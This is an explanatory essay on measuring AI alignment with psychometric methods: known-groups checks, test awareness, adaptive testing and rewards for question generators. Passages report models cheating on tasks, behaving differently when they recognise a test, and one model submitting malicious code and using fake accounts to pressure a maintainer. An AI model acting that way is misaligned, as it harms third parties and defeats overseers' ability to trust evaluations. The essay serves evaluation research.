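Even if a judge agreed perfectly with humans about each conversation, the scenarios could still fail to bring out the behaviour. Psychometricians check for this kind of problem with a known-groups comparison, in which they give a test to two groups that should differ in the trait. For example, they might give a depression questionnaire to patients diagnosed with depression and to healthy volunteers. If the groups score the same, the test is probably flawed.

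Gupta and colleagues made their own groups. They chose ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users and deliberately poor work on safety research. For each one, they used the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell a Claude model to behave that way. They then ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times. The judge and the model playing the user had no access to the instructions.

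Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every behaviour but self-promotion, one of the ten tested. The researchers read the self-promotion conversations and found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. If they are right, the two groups did not really differ, so the failure to separate them is little evidence against the test. Known-groups comparisons often have this ambiguity because they depend on evidence that the groups differ.

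The comparison also gives us a pair of models whose order on one trait is known in advance, which most alignment tests lack. If the normal model failed a scenario more often than the instructed one, that would count against the scenario's writer.

But success on planted faults doesn't guarantee success on natural ones. In this experiment, Bloom wrote its scenarios from the exact text used to instruct the model to misbehave. A developer looking for a natural fault may not know how to describe it. The fault may also appear only in situations that nobody has thought of, whereas the instructed models had their instructions in every conversation.

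Not all the planted faults were obvious, though. In one set of conversations, a model instructed to show "contextual optimism" scored 7 or more in only 24% and 1 to 3 in 60%. This makes the test more realistic in one respect, because a natural fault might also appear only occasionally. It also shows that a single scenario can easily miss a behaviour the model has.

A question writer rewarded for separating these pairs might learn to detect how the fault was planted instead of the fault itself. For example, it could ask the model to repeat its system prompt. This would identify nearly every instructed model that complied, but it would be useless for a fault that came from training. Researchers could reduce the problem by planting some faults through training and by testing the writer's questions on faults that weren't used to calculate its reward.

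Comparisons with naturally different models would be more convincing. In one small check of this kind, Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to rank four Claude models by how much each favours its own work, and got the same order as an earlier evaluation by Anthropic. A random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. But Bloom's example conversations copied the format of the earlier evaluation, so the two tests could share flaws.

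The order was less stable when the researchers changed Bloom's settings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement among the rankings. W was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples, but only 0.38 when they changed how much reasoning Bloom's own models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every case, so most of the instability was among the other three.

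### Awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well on a test may be well aligned, or it may have recognised the test. If some models recognise tests more often than others, a question can separate models very well and still measure recognition instead of alignment.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a single line of text produced this kind of separation. On a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 34%. Adding a line at the start identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered these rates to 53% and 7%.

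The gap between the two models doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. The version with the extra line is therefore the better question by the measures used so far, even though the added separation comes entirely from how the models respond to that line. peralice calls the results tentative, and the comparison used only one task. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws that was not set up as a trap, which suggests that its low cheating rate on obvious traps overstates its honesty.

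Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, in one direction when the explanation was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

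These results may be compatible with peralice's, since the added line mentioned both that it was a benchmark and what it measured. They also point to a different threat to validity. If models have to guess what a scenario is testing, their scores will depend partly on whether they guess correctly. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps between tests and real use in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

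In Bloom's own tests, only four of the 16 models repeatedly showed signs of recognising an evaluation: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4. Sonnet 4.5 was also the model that favoured its own work least. It favoured its own work less in conversations where it showed signs of recognising the test, so this recognition could explain part of its good result. The effect seems to have been small, because removing conversations in which the model seemed aware of the test, or which were unrealistic or invalid, raised the rate of self-favouring only slightly.

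The panel can also change quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. A question that separated Chinese from American models early in 2026 may have done so because only the American models recognised it as a test. The same question might not separate their successors.

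Even specialists can disagree about why one model behaves better than another. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic and AISI both investigated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but not on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

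One response is to measure awareness separately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell an evaluation from real use. With both results, researchers can check whether the models that behave best are simply the ones that recognise tests best, though four models are too few for a clear answer.

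To detect whether a model is aware of being tested, researchers often read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. If a model's written reasoning reveals less of what drives its behaviour, then reasoning that never mentions a test is weaker evidence that the model took the situation as real.

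Another option is to use material that doesn't look like a test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose supplementing invented prompts, which models may recognise as tests, with real conversations. Question writers could also produce two versions of each scenario, one more obviously artificial than the other, and check whether the models rank in the same order on both.

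Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model says it is being tested. After the AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test deserves less weight, so a question may be useful for finding faults even if passing it can't show which model is better aligned.

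## Adaptive tests and generators steered by item statistics

Most of the tests described so far give every model the same questions. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, so stronger models get harder questions. How useful a question is then depends on the ability of the model answering it and on which other questions are available.

### A short adaptive test

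An adaptive test draws on an item bank, a set of questions whose difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) researchers have already estimated from other models' answers. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Choose the unused item that gives the most information at that ability.
3. Score the model's answer.
4. Update the estimate, and stop if it is precise enough or the test has reached its maximum length.

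The example below uses a bank of three items. Before the first answer, the estimated ability is 0, the average, with a standard error of 1.

| Item | a | b | Information at the start (θ = 0) | After one answer (θ = 0.49) | After two answers (θ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | used | used |
| H | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 | used |
| J | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The test starts with G, which discriminates less than the other two but whose difficulty matches the current estimate. If the model solves G, the estimate rises to 0.49. This is the ability that maximises the probability of the answers so far, multiplied by a bell curve centred on 0. Without the bell curve, a single correct answer would send the estimate to infinity.

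Item H now gives the most information, so it comes next. If the model fails H, the estimate drops to 0.25 and the standard error falls to 0.68. If it solves H, the estimate rises to 1.12.

Only item J is left. A model with an ability of 0.25 would solve it 92% of the time, so the answer will probably add little. A new item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.25 would give twice as much information (0.56) as J, even though J has the higher discrimination.

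### Fluid Benchmarking

Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, is an adaptive test that works this way. Its question bank came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and covered six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, using results from 102 language models. They then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points during each one's training. An adaptive test should be especially useful during training, because a model can solve only the easiest questions at first and needs harder ones as it improves.

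The table compares the adaptive test with two simpler methods that choose questions at random. One scores models by accuracy, and the other by the ability that item response theory (IRT) estimates from the same answers. Rank error is the average number of places between the rank predicted from a model's score and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Variation is how much scores fluctuated between successive points in training, relative to the overall change. Lower is better for both.

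| Questions | Rank error: random, accuracy | Rank error: random, IRT | Rank error: adaptive | Variation: random, accuracy | Variation: random, IRT | Variation: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With ten questions, the adaptive test halved the rank error and cut variation by almost two thirds. Hofmann and colleagues report that on MMLU the adaptive test beat random selection on both measures with one fiftieth as many questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, ten adaptive questions did almost as well as 500 random ones. Differences of one or two places may be noise, since the simplest method's rank error rose when the number of questions increased from 50 to 100.

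The researchers credit IRT scoring with the better validity and adaptive selection with the lower variation. That explanation fits the results for 50 questions or more, but with only ten questions, IRT scoring reduced variation more (by 10.8) than adaptive selection did (by 7.5).

They also compared Fluid Benchmarking with earlier ways of shortening a test. metabench, a fixed set of questions selected with IRT, had almost the same rank error as an adaptive test of the same length (8.7 against 8.6), but three times the variation. MAGI, a harder version of MMLU with 1,848 questions, had a rank error of 14.5, compared with 8.3 for the same number of adaptive questions. Hard questions were a poor choice for these models, which were still in training and could solve few of them.

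The adaptive test also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. In MMLU, where human reviewers had marked the errors, a random selection of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive selection contained 0.01. A wrong key usually lowers an item's estimated discrimination, so the test rarely chooses that item. But an adaptive test would often choose items that discriminate well on the wrong trait.

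The number of questions needed to reach a given precision varied too. For one model on HellaSwag, it rose from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway through.

### Later adaptive tests of models

Later studies confirm that adaptive tests can be much shorter, but their advantage over random selection shrinks as tests get longer. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system calibrated on more than 3,000 models. ATLAS stops when its estimate of a model's ability is precise enough, which took 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. On TruthfulQA, its average error was 0.064 after 48 questions, compared with 0.103 for 100 random questions.

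That comparison favours ATLAS, because the "true" abilities come from the same fitted curves that it uses to choose questions. When the researchers estimated each model's accuracy on the full benchmark instead, ATLAS was off by 2.3 percentage points and the 100 random questions by 2.1. ATLAS used about half as many questions but was no more accurate.

Safety tests show a similar pattern. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. At 25 questions the advantage was 4% to 21%, and at 50, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight.

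Adaptive tests are also vulnerable to errors in estimated discrimination, because they favour the items with the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too high by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked how well those items discriminated in the other. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their original discrimination. Statistical priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Any list of a question writer's best questions would have the same problem if it used the same answers to choose the questions and to report how good they were.

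Small panels make the estimates worse. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. A new benchmark may have no estimates at all, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that adaptive methods typically need an already calibrated item bank.

Item statistics estimated on older models also fit newer models less well. Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated ATLAS's ARC questions on models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on later ones. The average error in its ability estimates was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

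*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. It concludes that separating two models of similar ability may take almost the full benchmark, and that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from the old ones. Both problems affect the most important comparisons, those between leading models, because these models are new and often close in ability. Adaptive tests therefore probably save the least in those comparisons.

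### What a new question adds to a bank

The main lesson for question writers is that the same question can be valuable in one bank and nearly worthless in another. A bank of 20 items, all with a = 2 and b = 0, measures average models well but strong ones badly. The table shows how much one more item would reduce the standard error, calculated without the bell curve used earlier.

| New item | Ability of the model | Standard error, before → after | Reduction |
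|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0 | 0.224 → 0.218 | 2% |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 2 | 0.841 → 0.775 | 8% |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 2 | 0.841 → 0.644 | 23% |

The second item discriminates only half as sharply as the first, but it helps more because the bank has nothing else at that level. If we rewarded discrimination alone, a writer would score higher by submitting another copy of the twenty items already in the bank. It makes more sense to value a new item by how much information it adds to the existing bank at the abilities we want to measure.

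In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) simulated an adaptive test with question banks of different sizes. The test reached a reliability of 0.95 after 31 questions when it could draw on all 5,236 questions from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. With a small part of that bank, it never reached 0.95 because it ran out of questions at the right difficulty. The simulated test-takers followed the fitted statistical model exactly, so the test would probably need more questions for real AI models.

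A bank can also have gaps in subject matter. Han and Huh, in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, list content balancing as one of the three parts of a conventional adaptive test. Without it, a mathematics test might choose only algebra questions because they are the most informative. A new geometry question could therefore be worth adding even if it were no more informative than the algebra questions.

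Adding up information still overstates the value of near-duplicates, as in the IEA study. A writer could fill a gap in the bank with one good question and nine reworded copies, and each copy would appear as valuable as the original.

New questions are usually most needed at the top of the scale, but their parameters are least certain there because few models in the panel can solve them. For questions that no model has solved, the parameters can't show which will separate the next generation of models.

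### Asking for a given difficulty

If a bank lacks questions at a certain difficulty, the obvious solution is to ask a model to write some. Truong and colleagues trained a question generator that takes a description of a benchmark and a target difficulty, and writes a question to match.

They estimated the difficulty of questions from 22 datasets using 172 models' answers. They then trained a simple model to predict difficulty from a question's text alone, so that they could estimate a new question's difficulty without having any model answer it.

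The generator itself was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned by imitation from existing questions labelled with their predicted difficulty. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

r = −|predicted difficulty − target difficulty|

This is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. For each final question, the generator wrote 64 candidates, and the researchers kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. The average miss was 0.12 for training targets and 0.15 for test targets, on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. With imitation alone, the average miss was nearly ten times larger.

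These figures are less impressive than they look, because they measure the distance to the predicted difficulty. The same predictor labelled the training questions, set the reward, selected from the 64 candidates and scored the result. The generator may have learned to write questions that the predictor rates as hard, whether or not models fail them.

Truong and colleagues generated two sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench and gave them to 35 real models, along with the original questions. For the eight models set aside for testing, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with those from the original questions. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.25 to 0.96, because there were only eight models. For the other 27 models the correlation was 0.96, but one of the two estimates used both the original and the generated questions, which raises the correlation.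 Neither correlation measures whether the questions had the difficulty the researchers asked for.

A generator that always hit its target difficulty could still write questions that don't separate models. Truong and colleagues used the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination. If all the models answer all the questions, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solve it. Items A, B and C from the eight-model example would get the same difficulty, because four models solved each one. A generator asked for that difficulty could write item C, which only the weaker models solve, and earn the full reward.

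The researchers chose the Rasch model because adding a discrimination parameter didn't improve their predictions of held-out answers, probably because they had too few models. The questions may still have differed in discrimination. In the eight safety benchmarks studied by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, estimated discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them.

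A generator could also aim for a target discrimination, but that would require predicting discrimination from a question's text. The attempts described earlier ranged from almost no success with Cambridge exam questions to moderate success with a checklist of flaws. A generator trained to score well on such a weak predictor would probably learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

### Discriminating examples in the prompt

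In *Generating Better Items for Cognitive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, an early attempt to aim for discrimination directly, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) used examples instead of a reward. Their questions give two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They had people's answers to existing questions in four categories, such as quantifiers ("several are available" and "all are available"). For each category, they showed GPT-3 the three most discriminating questions and the three least discriminating, labelled as such, and asked for more like the most discriminating ones.

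GPT-3 wrote 400 questions, and 92 passed review by four doctoral students. The researchers gave 60 of these, 15 from each category, to 18 people, who also answered the original human-written questions. In three of the four categories, the GPT-3 questions had a higher average correlation with the total score than the human-written ones. In the fourth, lexical entailment (questions that turn on the meaning of single words), their correlation was noticeably lower.

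With 18 people, chance typically moves a question's correlation by about 0.24. The comparison also favoured GPT-3, because reviewers had rejected 77% of its questions, while the original set included at least one question with negative discrimination in every category. Most importantly, the experiment didn't test a prompt without the discrimination labels, so we can't tell whether GPT-3 learned anything from them or whether the result came mostly from the review.

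The examples may also have been less informative than their labels suggested. Chance partly determines which questions rank as most and least discriminating in a small study, as the split-half results for AdvBench and HarmBench show. Laverghetta and Licato used only three of each because the difference in discrimination between the two groups became negligible with more. A current model might learn more from hundreds of questions with well-measured discrimination, although GPT-5.5 gained nothing within exam levels from four such examples in the study by Chen and colleagues.

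### Exposure

An adaptive test that always picks the most informative item will use a few items again and again. The share of test-takers who see an item, called its exposure, can then be extremely uneven across items (Chang and Ying, *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing*, 1999). When people take an exam on different days, those who have seen a question can pass it on to others, and an item that circulates "no longer measures what it did" (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

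The loss can be large. On an item with a = 2 and b = 0, 12% of fairly weak test-takers (θ = −1) and 88% of fairly strong ones (θ = +1) normally answer correctly. If half of each group already knows the answer, the rates rise to 56% and 94%, and the gap between the groups halves from 76 to 38 percentage points. If the test still uses the old difficulty, it will also overestimate test-takers' ability, a bias that *Influence of Item Pool Characteristics on Repeated Measures for Student Growth* (2014) mentions as a threat to adaptive tests.

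Test designers therefore limit exposure. Under the Sympson-Hetter method (1985), after selecting an item, the test uses it with a certain probability and otherwise moves on to another. Designers adjust these probabilities in simulations until no item exceeds a set exposure limit. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Duolingo English Test, gives about 20% as a common limit for high-stakes exams. The target in the study was 1%, and in 100,000 simulated tests the most-used items reached 1.1% to 1.2%.

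Chang and Ying proposed dividing the item bank into layers by discrimination, starting with the least discriminating layer and saving the most discriminating items for the end. Early in a test, the ability estimate may be far off, and a highly discriminating item chosen to match it would be wasted. When an item's difficulty is 2 away from the test-taker's true ability, an item with discrimination a = 2 gives 0.07 units of information, less than the 0.10 from an item with a = 1. At a distance of 1, though, the a = 2 item gives twice as much information as the a = 1 item. Saving the most discriminating items therefore reduces precision somewhat unless the early estimate is badly wrong, but it spreads item use more evenly.

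*A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Gu, Ling and Qu, 2019) cites research that found the a-stratified method may use too few highly discriminating items late in the test. A refined version, which takes more items from the more discriminating layers, improves precision.

Exposure limits also create a steady need for new questions. The system by Sharpnack and colleagues adds new questions to the live test without a separate trial. It predicts their parameters from features such as how common a word is, gives uncertain questions less influence on the score, and deliberately uses them in the test to learn more about them. In simulations, this did not make the ability estimates less accurate. The approach would suit a model that writes many questions, but calibrating a question traditionally takes hundreds of answers, and few panels of models are that large.

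Limiting exposure protects a bank of questions for models only if the bank is private. Models don't pass questions to each other after a test, but a published question can end up in the training data of many later models at once, however rarely any test has used it. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items and keeps exposure below 12%. Its questions come from public benchmarks, though, and Li, Tang and colleagues have published the calibrated banks too, so developers can look up which questions matter most.

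How often an adaptive test uses a question is an ambiguous sign of quality. Without exposure control, heavy use suggests that the question had high estimated discrimination at the abilities of the models tested. With a strict limit on how often each question is used, the best questions may all reach the same maximum, so their counts won't show which is best. A leaked question may also stay in heavy use until someone re-estimates its parameters.

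## What a reward for question writers should pay for

Training a question writer requires a single numerical score for each question's quality. The table compares seven possible scores, starting with the easiest to collect.

| Payment for | What it needs | A bad question that earns it | Has anyone trained a writer on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | readers, or a model of their preferences | a pleasant one that everyone solves | yes, for research questions |
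| Failure rate | one solver and an answer key | one with a wrong key | yes, often |
| Spread | a panel, or many attempts by one solver | one that only the weaker half solves | yes, mostly with one solver |
| Success by exactly one of two solvers | two solvers and a key | one that both solve half the time | yes, in Ask-E |
| Ordered difference | solvers whose order on the trait is known | one that weaker models fail only because of its format | yes, with two fixed solvers |
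| Item-rest correlation | a panel and other questions to compare with | one of ten copies | none found |
| Added information | a calibrated item bank and a large panel | a reworded copy of a useful question | none found |

### Rewards that researchers have tried

Most of these experiments trained a writer in order to improve the solver. They show whether the solver got better, but not whether the questions would separate models.

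Writers are commonly rewarded for the solver's failure rate. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a variant that gives this reward only if the solver succeeds at least once and fails at least once. The variant gives no reward for most questions with wrong answer keys, because the solver never matches those keys. But if the solver matches a wrong key once in eight attempts, the writer still gets 0.875.

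Like R-Zero, other systems reward something close to spread. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the writer of a programming problem gets a reward of 1 if the solver passes some but not all of the tests. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried R-Zero's reward in a different system, where it lowered the solver's final accuracy by 2%. The paper suggests that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of its design.

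To reward questions that people approve of, *IntelliAsk* (2026) trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to train a writer of critical questions about research, which are not test items. *CasePlay* (2026), which trains on medical case reports, combines the solver's accuracy with a model's assessment of whether the question requires several clues and several steps of reasoning, and whether its wrong options are plausible.

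Searches of arXiv found no question-writing model trained directly on item-rest correlation, the discrimination parameter or information. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) comes close, exploring whether feedback from a verifier can make the checking points a model writes for scientific images more discriminating.

Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 to write questions of a requested difficulty. They had question-answering systems of varying ability answer existing reading-comprehension questions, and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from the results. They then trained Llama on pairs of questions to prefer the one closer to the requested difficulty. The same method could use pairs ordered by discrimination, but the Rasch model doesn't estimate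 discrimination, so they would have needed a different statistical model and probably many more test-takers. The data that Truong and colleagues used for their question generator had only about one model for every thousand questions.

### Luck in small panels

Suppose ten unrelated models answer a question that has nothing to do with their ability. The usual test of a correlation r in a panel of n models uses

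t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

For r = 0.7 and n = 10, t is 2.77. A value at least that high occurs by chance about 1.2% of the time, so about one worthless question in 80 will have a measured correlation of 0.7 or more, well above the average of 0.51 in the art-history benchmark *EduArt*.

Suppose a writer submits 1,000 questions, of which 900 are worthless and 100 have a true correlation of 0.5. With ten models, the measured correlation will exceed 0.7 for about 11 of the worthless questions and 22 of the good ones. If we reward only questions above 0.7, a third of the rewards will go to worthless questions.

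If we make the reward proportional to the correlation, with a penalty when it is negative, a worthless question gets zero reward on average. Luck then slows training but doesn't push the writer in a particular direction. If we reward only the highest scores, we reward lucky questions without penalizing unlucky ones, so the writer can gain from questions that models answer at random.

Related models make the problem worse. If the ten models are five pairs of near-copies, the panel gives about as much evidence as five models, and the chance that a worthless question scores above 0.7 rises from 1.2% to about 9%.

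Asking each model the same question many times doesn't solve this. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that repetition can reduce the noise in one model's result but adds no independent test-takers. In the paper's simulations, the uncertainty in a question's parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models.

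Their simulations also suggest that recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer provides more information than recording only whether it was right. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong results, adding 50 with probabilities improved the estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong results. The simulations assume that probabilities are less noisy than right-or-wrong results. Some developers don't publish these probabilities, and they are hard to define for a model that reasons before it answers.

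### Correcting for overestimated questions

Adaptive tests also tend to favour overestimated questions, as the results for AdvBench and HarmBench showed. *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* (van der Linden and Glas, 2001) treats this as one case of the general statistical problem of choosing the best of many things by noisy estimates.

*Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) gives an example with 100 simulated questions that are all equally good, with a true discrimination of 1.4. Their estimated parameters differ only because of small estimation errors, with a standard error of 0.05 for discrimination. A test made of the ten questions that look most informative appears to give 20% more information than it does.

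Estimates of a question's discrimination would have much larger errors with a panel of language models than with a large human sample. In a real question bank that Veldkamp and Verschoor used, 41,500 people had answered the questions, and the standard error of discrimination was 0.02. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so a panel of 100 models would give a standard error of about 0.4.

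One correction is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average question. The corrected value is

average + k × (estimate − average), where k = v / (v + e²)

Here v is the variance of the true values across questions, and e is the standard error of one estimate. Suppose true correlations average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With ten models, e is about 0.33 and k is 0.17, so an observed correlation of 0.7 shrinks to 0.37. With 100 models, it shrinks only to about 0.57.

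Shrinkage makes the size of the reward more realistic, but if every question has the same standard error, it doesn't change their order. A question that ranked first by luck still ranks first, so shrinkage alone can't fix a prize for the best question.

The evidence from adaptive tests is also mixed. In one simulation by Veldkamp and Verschoor, errors in the estimated parameters made ability estimates 6% to 17% less accurate than the true parameters would have. Lowering the information values of the most informative questions reduced this loss to 5% to 9%. But in a smaller simulation, none of the five corrections compared made ability estimates more accurate than ordinary selection did.

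Van der Linden and Glas propose cross-validation, which means checking the chosen questions on data that wasn't used to choose them. In the example with 1,000 questions, we could give the 33 winners to ten new models. The 11 worthless questions would average a correlation of about zero, and the 22 good ones about 0.5. If we based the reward only on the new models' results, luck in the first round would no longer matter.

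The new models should come from different families than the old ones. But over thousands of training steps, the writer could also learn the peculiarities of any panel whose answers determine its reward. Testing the trained writer therefore requires another group of models that never affects the reward.

### The attenuation paradox

Maximising discrimination can make a test worse, even with perfect estimates. According to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Gulliksen discovered in 1945 that making a test's scores more reliable can make them less valid. Loevinger discussed this in 1954 as the "attenuation paradox".

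The following example uses the set-up from *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items* (Tucker, 1946), in which ability follows a bell curve and all the questions are equivalent. The test has 20 questions of average difficulty. Reliability shows how consistently the score ranks test-takers, and the last column shows how well the score tracks their true ability.

| Discrimination of every question (a) | Reliability | Correlation of score with ability |
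|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, every model of above-average ability solves all 20 questions and every other model solves none. The result is perfectly repeatable, but it only divides the models into two groups, which a single question would also do.

Spreading the questions over different difficulties fixes this. Twenty perfectly sharp questions at 20 levels would divide the models into 21 groups. But if the reward is based on item-rest correlation, the writer gets a higher reward by giving every question the same difficulty. Two perfectly sharp questions at the same level have a correlation of 1, while the correlation is only 0.19 if one is at an ability of −1 and the other at +1.

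The paradox may be uncommon in practice. Lord (1954) argued in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure for it, because the relation between score and ability is curved. With a better measure, the paradox still occurred, but over a smaller range. Lord also thought it was easy to exaggerate how often the paradox affects real tests.

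A question's discrimination, the parameter a, depends on how widely ability varies in the panel. The same question gets a higher a when the panel mixes very weak and very strong models. A writer trained to raise a would also push towards extreme values, such as 5, that are rare in ordinary exams. *Resolving the attenuation paradox* recommends choosing questions with similar discrimination, as the Rasch model requires, instead of those with the highest.

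### Copies and circular scores

Item response theory assumes local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its result on one question doesn't help predict its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails when questions are paraphrases, share a passage or reward the same narrow trick. It can fail even when the model has no memory of the other question.

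Item-rest correlation is especially vulnerable because it measures each question against the others. Suppose a test has ten sound questions, each with a = 1, b = 0 and an item-rest correlation of about 0.33. A writer adds ten copies of a question that half the models solve for reasons unrelated to ability. Each model gets all ten copies right or all ten wrong.

The copies now make up half the test, and each correlates at 0.87 with the rest. The correlations of the sound questions fall to about 0.14. The reward now favors the worthless questions over the sound ones, because the worthless questions define what the test measures.

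We can avoid this circularity by judging new questions against an anchor bank, a fixed set of questions that the writer didn't produce and can't change. Experts should check that the anchor questions measure the intended trait, because any flaw they share will also affect the reward. Using an anchor bank reduces the reward for copying but doesn't prevent it. Ten copies of a good question would each correlate well with the anchor bank, so the writer would be rewarded ten times for about one question's worth of information.

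### Differences that one ability score misses

An anchor bank usually gives each model one score, but two models with the same score can get very different questions right. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One variant of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 questions and a version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 3,239, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right.

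Ask-E's rule would treat all 2,158 questions as successes for this pair. If we instead gave +1 when only Phi was right and −1 when only DeepSeek was right, the total would be 1,086 − 1,072 = 14. Most of the disagreement doesn't show which model is better overall.

To study such patterns, Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model (LSIRM). It places models and questions on a map and gives the chance of success as

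P = σ(ability + easiness − distance)

where σ is the same function as in the two-parameter model. A model does better on questions close to it on the map than its ability alone would predict.

On the map, questions from the same task often clustered by their correct answer. In one yes-or-no task, the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. A writer rewarded for separating these two models could earn the reward just by writing questions whose answer is "Yes".

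Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers were correct, and removed that part. Phi fell from 396th place to 814th, while DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. But the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. In a separate check with 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the correlation with a ranking based on the full text of the answers from 0.98 to 0.88.

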